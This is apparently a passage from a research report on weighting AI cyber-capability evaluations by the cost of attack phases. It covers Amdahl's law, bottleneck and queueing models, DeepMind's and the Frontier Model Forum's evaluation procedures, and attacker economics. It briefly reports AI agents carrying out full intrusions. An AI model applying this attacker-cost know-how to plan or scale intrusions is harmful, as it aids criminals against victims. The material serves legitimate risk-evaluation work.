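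### Where the formula breaks down

Amdahl's law applies only if the attacker bears the cost of every phase, the total cost is the sum of the phase costs, and automating one phase doesn't change the rest of the attack. It doesn't give the calendar time saved if phases overlap, and it overstates the saving if the attacker skips a phase or buys its result.

Suppose writing an exploit costs $40,000 and the rest of the attack costs $60,000. If AI cuts the cost of writing the exploit to $4,000, the total falls from $100,000 to $64,000, and the formula gives a reduction by a factor of about 1.6. But if the attacker was already buying a suitable exploit for $5,000, AI reduces the total only from $65,000 to $64,000. The share p therefore has to reflect what the attacker actually pays. NotPetya's attackers used a leaked exploit, so that part of the work was already free.

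The formula can also greatly understate AI's effect when a group lacks the skill for a phase, because the phase's percentage of the total doesn't show whether the group can carry it out at all. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* reports that no AI model could complete AISI's expert-level narrow tasks before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded in 73% of attempts. That progress would have made some attacks possible for the first time for anyone who lacked those skills and had access to the model without its safeguards.

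*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the phases' chances of success, so doubling the chance in one phase doubles the chance of completing the attack. Suppose a group succeeds in the last phase 40% of the time and has to start the whole attack again after each failure. If AI raises that rate to 80%, the average cost of a successful attack halves. Based on the survey's average shares, that saves more than making weaponization free, and the saving would be the same if the last phase took only 1% of the work.

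Attackers may also change their methods when one phase becomes cheap. In an invented example, a criminal spends $5,000 researching each target and $1,000 writing a convincing message. If 30% of attempts succeed, each success costs $20,000. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $10, the cost per success falls by a factor of 1.2 under Amdahl's law. But the criminal could also drop the research, even though AI hasn't automated it, and send generic messages at $10 each. If one in 1,000 works, each success costs $10,000, half the original amount.

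Such a switch needs thousands of acceptable targets, so it suits a ransomware gang much better than a spy who wants one company's files. It also gives defenders far more messages to notice.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* points to a related objection to Amdahl's law, known as Gustafson's law. People with faster tools often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. If weaponization became ten times cheaper and an attacker kept spending the same amount on it, they could have ten times as many exploits. The extra exploits would be worth having only if they let the attacker reach new victims, and each victim would still require work in the other phases.

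### Attacks per year

Costs add up across phases, but the number of attacks a group can make often depends on its slowest phase. Phetmanee (2026), in *Constraint Migration*, models a process as a series of stages, each with a fixed capacity. Output equals the smallest capacity, and it rises only if every stage tied for the smallest improves. If AI can't speed up some stages, perhaps because a person has to make the decisions, output can never exceed the capacity of the slowest of those stages.

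In the hypothetical intrusion described earlier, the specialist's time limited the group to 10 thefts a year, although the other staff had time for 15. Making the specialist ten times faster would therefore add only five thefts a year, and none if the other staff also had time for only 10.

One person who does every phase alone would need 75 human-days for each theft in that example, including 20 for weaponization. Cutting those 20 days to two leaves 57, so the person can carry out 1.3 times as many thefts. This person can spend the time saved on tools on the other phases, as Amdahl's law assumes. The slowest-phase rule fits groups whose specialists can't do each other's jobs.

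Phetmanee proves these results mathematically but doesn't test them on real operations, and the model leaves out chance, parallel work and repeated attempts. The PaperCut campaign is at least consistent with the model, since the attacker got into 395 organisations but took full control of the network at only 12.

### One victim or a hundred

A saving also depends on how many victims share the cost. If F is the fixed cost of a campaign, m the marginal cost of each victim and N the number of victims, then:

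cost per victim = F/N + m

Suppose F is $200,000 and m is $20,000. The last two columns of the table show the factor by which the cost per victim falls when AI cuts either F or m by 90%.

| Victims | Original cost per victim | After cutting F by 90% | After cutting m by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $220,000 | 5.5 times cheaper | 1.09 times cheaper |
| 10 | $40,000 | 1.8 times cheaper | 1.8 times cheaper |
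| 100 | $22,000 | 1.09 times cheaper | 5.5 times cheaper |

The two cuts save the same amount when N equals F/m, which is ten victims here. With fewer victims, AI saves more by reducing the fixed work, such as developing an exploit, and with more victims it saves more by reducing the work that each one requires.

A high F protects users of rare programs, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, while a high m protects small organisations. The attacker in this example would lose money on a victim that yields only $5,000, even with a free exploit, because the remaining work costs $20,000. Cutting m to $2,000 makes the same victim profitable if the attacker can spread the fixed cost over enough victims.

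### Why cheaper attacks may not mean more attacks

The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* begins by asking why, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, they don't carry out 2,000. Something must be limiting the number of attacks, and making one phase cheaper will make little difference unless it affects that limit.

According to the institute, an advance in AI significantly increases the number of attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, no important thermostatic effect intervenes, and attackers benefit more than defenders. A step is rate-limiting if it gets much harder as attackers do more of it, for example because they run out of computers that are easy to infect. A thermostatic effect is a response to the attacks, such as better defences or more prosecutions.

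The institute identifies five bottlenecks in targeted phishing: choosing targets, writing to them, moving between machines, gaining higher privileges and finding valuable data. An AI that only writes perfect emails eases one of them. The institute expects little growth in denial-of-service attacks that flood a network with generic traffic, because AI doesn't increase the number of vulnerable computers or of profitable, unprotected victims. It expects more growth in attacks that imitate real visitors to a website, because AI could tailor each attack.

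*The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, also from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, gives examples of the limits. One expert says that ransomware attacks surge when a cheap exploit appears and subside within a couple of weeks, once the gangs run out of vulnerable organisations to attack. Another says that state attackers are generally limited by the intelligence they need for an operation, not their technical ability. Cheaper exploits would do little for them. Fear of retaliation can also restrain people who could easily attack more often. One ransomware gang, for instance, apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital.

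One weakness of the cost-based approach is that an expensive phase does not necessarily limit the number of attacks. If suitable victims are scarce, a cheap phase can be the limit. The Golden Gate Institute for AI objects that Rodriguez and colleagues do not consider how attackers and defenders adjust to each other, or softer skills such as money laundering.

The requirement that AI help with every rate-limiting step is probably too strict, though, because most steps become harder gradually. If each victim costs a little more to find than the last, a gang that saves money on exploits can afford to search a little longer, so attacks increase somewhat even if AI doesn't help with the search. The requirement holds only when a step has a hard limit, as in Phetmanee's model.

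The Golden Gate Institute for AI's forecasts are also less reliable than its general argument. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* describes itself as an early, partial draft written with a panel of experts. In the phishing analysis, the institute said that fully automating movement between machines might require AI as capable as a typical human expert at most tasks, but CrowdStrike found that AI agents were already carrying out full intrusions by 2026.

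The same reasoning applies to defence. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that about 80% of flaws already have a patch on the day they become public. Writing patches faster therefore helps little, because the slow part is getting organisations to install them.

### Was the exploit the bottleneck?

Ezra and Zhang (2026), in the Andreessen Horowitz essay *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, argue that a single phase is decisive. For 20 years, they say, the main obstacle in cyberattacks was the time and expertise needed to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. They say the time this took fell from days or months to minutes or hours in 2025 and 2026, while patching got no faster. They expect outbreaks like those of 2003 and 2017, but not the collapse of the power grid or the internet.

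The authors have an interest in the conclusion. Ezra and Zhang's *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (2026), published the next day, is subtitled "Six generational opportunities we see" and argues for products that protect systems without waiting for a patch. Their evidence still deserves attention, and the National Academies, which have no such stake, partly agree. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, they expect AI to favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, expertise and effort that attacks require, a broader claim that does not single out exploits.

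The essay cites as evidence that attackers have used only about 6% of published flaws. Ezra and Zhang cite Timothée Chauvin of the research group Epoch, who thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest. But in the work-averse model of Allodi and colleagues, attackers ignore most flaws because an exploit they already have reaches nearly the same machines. The 6% figure fits both explanations, but they predict different results if exploits take less work to develop. There should be many new victims if Chauvin is right, whereas many of the new exploits would add almost none if Allodi and colleagues are right.

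The essay's historical cases are more informative. Metasploit, a toolkit released in 2003, made it easy to use exploits that others had written, but the feared wave of amateur attacks did not end the internet. Ezra and Zhang explain that somebody still had to write each exploit, choose a target and run the attack. In 2017, the leaked American exploit EternalBlue removed the need for attackers to write their own. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out, disrupting 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and NotPetya followed.

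These cases support the Golden Gate Institute's position better than they support the claim in the essay's title. WannaCry and NotPetya had a free exploit, but they also spread by themselves, so each further victim took almost no work. They don't show how much a free exploit would have helped attackers who still had to work through every network by hand.

Ezra and Zhang make a wider argument than their essay's title suggests. They say that AI is reducing the cost of skilled labour at every step, so organisations are no longer protected by being "too small to target". This is an argument about m, the cost per victim. They add that two of the largest incidents of autumn 2026 did not depend on a new flaw. One was a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration, through controllers whose weaknesses had been public for months. The other was a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that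 went through one engineer's laptop, so cheaper exploit development can't have been decisive in either incident.

Outside companies can also keep fast exploits from leading to mass break-ins. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, leaked before a patch was ready. Attackers were trying to exploit them four days before the official disclosure. According to Ezra and Zhang, hosting and content-delivery companies blocked attacks before they reached unpatched servers, but 2.6 to 4.4 million installations outside that protection stayed exposed.

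### Faster exploitation in a queueing model

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model this race between attackers and defenders mathematically. In their model, defenders discover each flaw after a random delay and put it in a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers gather around the flaw. Each active attacker attracts others at rate λ, exploits the flaw at rate θ and then leaves. The number of attackers therefore tends to grow at the rate:

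κ = λ − θ

A higher θ means faster exploitation, but attackers also leave sooner and have less time to attract others. If λ is low, faster exploitation always increases the expected number of exploits per flaw. If λ is higher, the number can rise and then fall as θ increases. The same happens in a second version of the model, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

The expected number of exploits is finite only if κ is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The average can be infinite even if attackers do not exploit every flaw endlessly, because the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that they dominate the average.

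In the example below, AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. The rate of new flaws and θ stay the same.

| | Before AI | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth, κ | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite |

Before AI, patching is the defenders' bottleneck. With AI, they have plenty of patching capacity, but they find vulnerabilities too slowly to keep up with the attackers. Equal improvements on both sides have moved the bottleneck and made the defenders much worse off.

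That outcome depends heavily on holding θ fixed. If AI also doubles θ, from 0.25 to 0.50, κ becomes 0.30 and the model's formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, down from the original 34. Faster exploitation would then leave the defenders better off than they were originally, instead of much worse off.

The model assumes that each attacker leaves after a single exploit, but real attackers may not. The PaperCut attacker used the same flaws against hundreds of organisations. An attacker who moves on to another victim adds exploits without reducing the number of attackers. The rates in the example are also illustrative, not measured. The model is therefore good evidence that faster exploitation need not lead to more exploitation, but it can't show whether exploitation would rise or fall in practice. Finding out would require data on how long attackers keep using a flaw and how many others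 follow them, which a cost profile doesn't include.

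## Turning phase costs into evaluation choices and weights

An evaluator with a cost profile still has to decide which sub-capabilities to test and how much weight to give each result. The evidence may be enough to make one decision but not the other. If experts agree that weaponization is expensive but estimate its share of the total cost at anywhere from 20% to 50%, the evaluator has good reason to test it, but not to give it a weight of exactly 36%.

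The two decisions are easy to confuse because the number of tests can act as a weight. If a suite has 30 exploit tasks and 10 phishing tasks, and the evaluator reports the share of tasks solved, exploits get three-quarters of the weight, even if the evaluator didn't intend that.

### DeepMind's four stages

Rodriguez and colleagues give the most complete procedure for deriving tests from attack costs. It begins with the "basket" of typical attacks: phishing, malware, denial of service, zero-day attacks, interception of traffic between two parties, and two common kinds of website attack.

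The second stage is to find the bottlenecks in each type of attack. For phishing, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) lists gathering information about the target, creating a malicious file or link, and delivering it. For denial of service, the list includes generating enough traffic, getting past defences and hiding the source. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa argue that testing these bottlenecks helps defenders decide where to spend their resources.

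In the third stage, the evaluator designs tests of how much AI reduces the cost of each bottleneck. The paper suggests measuring how long the model takes compared with a person or ordinary software, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task against many targets. The fourth stage combines these measurements into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could disrupt the economics of attacks.

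The 2025 study completed only part of its own procedure. The team chose 50 existing challenges from Pattern Labs' unpublished library, so that the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The paper reports only one of the four kinds of measurement, success rates. A heat map illustrates possible cost reductions by phase for six of the seven attack types, but the paper doesn't explain how to combine these reductions into one score. The survey's cost shares helped confirm which bottlenecks mattered but were not used in the challenge results.

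### The 2025 results

In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text within 30 turns, issuing one command per turn. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

The paper doesn't say how many challenges lie behind each skill's success rate. The last two columns below are inferred.

| Skill | Success rate | Implied result | Implied share of the 50 |
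|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 | 30% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 20% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 18% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 32% |

These are the only whole numbers that fit all four percentages and add up to 11 successes in 50 challenges, assuming each challenge belongs to one skill and each rate is the share of challenges solved. If these numbers are right, exploitation had the most weight in the overall result of 11 out of 50, and other tests already covered it heavily.

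The reconnaissance and exploitation rates would also each rest on a single success. One more solved exploit would have doubled the exploitation rate to 12.5%. With one success in 16, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 30%, so reporting the rate to two decimal places is far too precise.

The model often mistyped commands or invented options for them, which ruined long tasks, and it tended to fall back on generic strategies. Failure therefore did not always mean that the model lacked the relevant skill.

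### Google's later tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes using experts' estimates of what each phase of past attacks cost, alongside the company's own estimates of how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. The company used these estimates to interpret its test results and to judge how well its safeguards would work. However, the published result was an unweighted count of challenges solved.

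Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. This put it above the company's alert threshold, a warning level below the "critical capability level" at which a model could add to severe harm. But it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Reweighting separate tasks does not test whether a model can link them together, so an evaluator also needs some tests of complete attacks.

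The count of solved challenges doesn't measure cost either. Google DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 10% chance of solving a challenge with 10 attempts and an 87% chance with 200. This scoring is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but it doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need, which for this model is 100 per success on average.

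The later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind updated its framework on 17 April 2026. The new version adds "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, includes independent outside testing in its assessment.

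### How other developers choose tests

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) sets out the members' danger thresholds as of January. These thresholds mostly describe things a model can do or help someone do, and none is a weighted average of phase scores.

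OpenAI's "High" level, for example, applies if a model automates either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Under a rule like this, one alarming ability is enough to reach the level, even if the model does badly elsewhere. In a weighted average, poor results in other phases could hide that ability. Meta has separate thresholds for breaking into a well-protected company network, for finding and exploiting zero-days, and for causing widespread economic damage through scams.

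Developers also cite different public tests. OpenAI has used CVE-Bench and Anthropic has used CyberGym, while Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have all used Cybench. Their private tests may have more in common. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes work with Pattern Labs, which also supplied DeepMind's 50 challenges. If a supplier's library doesn't cover some skill, several developers could fail to test for it.

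The Frontier Model Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test for abilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. They ask whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges, for instance by moving between machines
- attacking a well-defended target without human help

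The first four tasks fall mainly under reconnaissance, weaponization and actions on objectives, the three phases with the largest average shares in the Google survey. None of the five tasks tests delivery separately, even though attackers first got in by deceiving people in 24 of the 60 campaigns Hagen examined. But the Forum lists social engineering among the skills developers already test, so the omission may matter little in practice.

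The guidance says that developers should consider these abilities together, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be enough, so it is more useful for choosing tests than for weighting them.

### Five bases for a weight

Cost share is only one possible basis for a weight. In the invented example below, AI could save 80% of the cost of researching targets, 40% of the cost of writing a new exploit and 30% of the cost of deceiving staff by phone.

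| Basis | Researching targets | Writing a new exploit | Deceiving staff by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the attack's cost | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Expected saving | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Skill barrier | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Prevalence | 35% | 5% | 60% |

**Expected saving** multiplies each cost share by the fraction that AI could save. Research gets 30 × 0.8 = 24 points, exploits get 20 and phone calls get 6, and dividing by the total of 50 gives the weights in the table. This is the best basis if the concern is that existing attackers will be able to work more cheaply. Google DeepMind's estimates for Gemini 3 Pro included both factors, but the company did not publish the results of multiplying them. An evaluator with no estimate of how much AI could save can use cost share alone, which sets an upper limit on the saving.

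**Skill barrier** weights each task by how many would-be attackers can't do it. It is appropriate when the concern is that AI will create new attackers, but it may give a lot of weight to a task that takes an expert only a day. **Prevalence** weights each task by how often real attacks include it. DeepMind weights individual techniques this way, but the paper gives no values. Prevalence is useful to defenders preparing for ordinary attacks, but it is a poor guide to attacks that are rare only because they have been too difficult.

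**Value of information** is different, because it determines where to spend testing effort and not how much a result should count:

value of a test = chance that it changes a decision × loss avoided − cost of the test

Suppose a wrong decision about safeguards would cost $1 million. Every recent model has passed a certain phishing test, so running it again has only a 1% chance of changing the decision. The expected benefit is $10,000, but the test costs $20,000, so it isn't worth running. A $50,000 exploit test with a 20% chance of changing the decision is worth $150,000 after its cost. The evaluator can skip the phishing test, assume a pass and still give phishing a large weight in the final score.

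Google DeepMind seems to have reasoned this way. It concentrated on the hardest 12 of its 50 challenges and retired its other cyber tests because they added little to what the benchmark already showed.

### Two models and three sets of weights

Suppose model A scores 80% on weaponization and 20% on each of the other six phases, while model B scores 20% on weaponization and 40% on each of the others. Which model is more dangerous depends on how the phases are weighted.

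| Weights | Weaponization's weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all seven phases | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| The Google survey's average cost shares | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| The same costs, with weaponization ten times cheaper | 5% | 23% | 39% |

If w is weaponization's weight, the scores are:

A = 20 + 60w  B = 40 − 20w

The two are equal when w is 25%, and A leads when w is higher. The survey's average is well above 25%, but an evaluator who thinks famous attacks inflated it and the typical share is nearer 20% should rank B first. B should also rank first for an evaluator worried about a campaign that spreads the cost of one exploit over many victims.

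The third row applies if attackers can already get cheap weaponization elsewhere. Model A then adds little, so its best skill should get less weight. The profile should therefore use the costs of an attacker who has the best tools already available, including other AI models. This fits the Forum's advice to compare a model with existing resources. The survey's experts assumed no AI, a reasonable baseline for 2025. By December 2026 that baseline was out of date, as AI models were building their own tools on AISI's Zero Energy network for a few hundred dollars a run.

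A test score also doesn't show how much work a model saves an attacker. A model that solves 80% of weaponization tasks might save much less than 80% of the work if somebody has to check every answer, or if the other 20% of tasks take most of the labour. An evaluator would have to time the work with and without the model before treating the totals as cost reductions.

### Estimating harm instead of cost

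*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the research organisation SaferAI, starts from expected harm and not from the attacker's costs. Each of its nine risk models combines four factors, which in simplified form give:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Yearly harm is the product of four factors, so modest increases in each one compound. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, yearly harm would roughly double. The report found that all four contributed to the increase in risk across its scenarios and that none played the key role.

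For each scenario, the team first estimated the harm without AI. It then estimated how the factors would change if attackers used a model with given scores on two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between, and language models simulating experts made them at larger scale. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but often gave much lower figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the estimated harm.

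Based on the models, AI seems to help most with three of ATT&CK's tactics: initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (disrupting or destroying the victim's systems or data). These fall mainly in the middle and at the end of the kill chain, but the largest average costs in the Google survey came at the beginning.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If a tool takes 100 human-days to build but the builders nearly always succeed, AI can save a lot of work without making success much more likely. AI can save almost no work on a fraudulent email that takes ten minutes to write, but if such emails usually fail, it can still greatly increase the number of break-ins. An evaluator who used only one approach would risk leaving out an important group of tests.

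The SaferAI ranking is still a weak basis for weights, because the benefit varied widely within each tactic.

### Cheap phases that an attack needs

One objection to cost weights is that they neglect low-cost phases that are indispensable. Installation accounts for only about 3% of the average cost in the Google survey. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time in each of the seven phases. If its success rate in installation alone drops to 10%, its cost-weighted score falls only from 90% to 87%, but its chance of completing all seven phases falls from 48% to 5%, assuming the phases are independent.

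How much this matters depends on whether a person can step in. The survey's average for installation works out to about four human-days. A skilled attacker could do that work and keep nearly all the savings from the other phases, so the cost-weighted score is about right for them. A beginner who can't do the work couldn't complete the attack, and neither could an AI agent acting alone. An evaluator can report a cost-weighted score for skilled attackers and, separately, a success rate on complete attacks for beginners and autonomous agents.

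If no realistic test of a complete attack is available, the evaluator could use minimum scores as a rough substitute, treating a model as capable of attacking alone only if it reaches the minimum in every phase. The right minimum for a phase depends on whether the attacker can try again. With a 10% success rate and independent attempts, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. That many attempts may be practical in weaponization, which happens away from the victim's network, but each attempt at installation would give defenders another chance to notice the attack.

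Minimum scores are also dangerous because one badly designed test can make a capable model look safe. A model might fail the installation test only because the evaluator gave it the wrong tools. Evaluators should therefore run a better test before treating a score below the minimum as reassuring. A low score in one phase also shouldn't cancel a warning about another, since a model that finds zero-days is a concern even if it can't do anything else.

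### Ranges and revisions

The cost shares are so uncertain that a single weighted score would look more precise than it is. In the two-model example, an evaluator might reasonably give weaponization a weight anywhere from 20%, the lower figure above, to 52%, the top of the range implied by the survey for attacks where it was a bottleneck. As the weight increases across that range, model A's score rises from 32% to 51% and model B's falls from 36% to 30%. The evaluator should report that model B ranks higher until the weight reaches about 25%, and model A ranks higher after that, because this is more informative than either score.

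Weights also need revising as attackers' costs change. Within 2025, Google's models went from solving one of the 12 hard challenges to solving 11, although the two tests used different set-ups. A yearly review could have missed most of that change. A fixed schedule therefore works better if some events also trigger an early review, such as a widely available model passing nearly all the tests for a phase. The Forum advises developers to update their threat models as new intelligence and incident reports arrive.

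DeepMind's comparison with inflation is useful here. Statisticians have to update their basket of goods as people's spending changes, but figures based on different baskets aren't directly comparable. In the example, model A's score falls from 41% to 23% only because the weights changed. Readers comparing the two published scores might conclude that AI had become less capable. To avoid this, an evaluator can rescore older models whenever the weights change and publish the results under both sets of weights.

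Better data would narrow the ranges. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, calls for "capability bottleneck analysis", which would identify the gaps that now limit attackers and examine how AI might remove or shift them. It also proposes a shared dataset of past operations and a method for deciding which cyber evaluations matter most. The experts ranked this area of work eighth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

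Several of the agenda's contributors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells evaluations to AI developers. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and says that independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the recommendations. The case for a shared dataset is strong despite this conflict, because the existing evidence is scattered across incident reports and case studies that describe attacks in different ways.

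Gekker and colleagues want the dataset to record the capabilities used in each operation, the target, the attacker's aims and constraints, the defences and the outcome. They also want analysts to treat states, criminals, terrorists and hacktivists separately. Their list of variables does not include the human-days or money spent on each phase. Those figures would be hard to collect. Without them, an evaluator could use the dataset to choose tests but would still need expert estimates to set cost weights.
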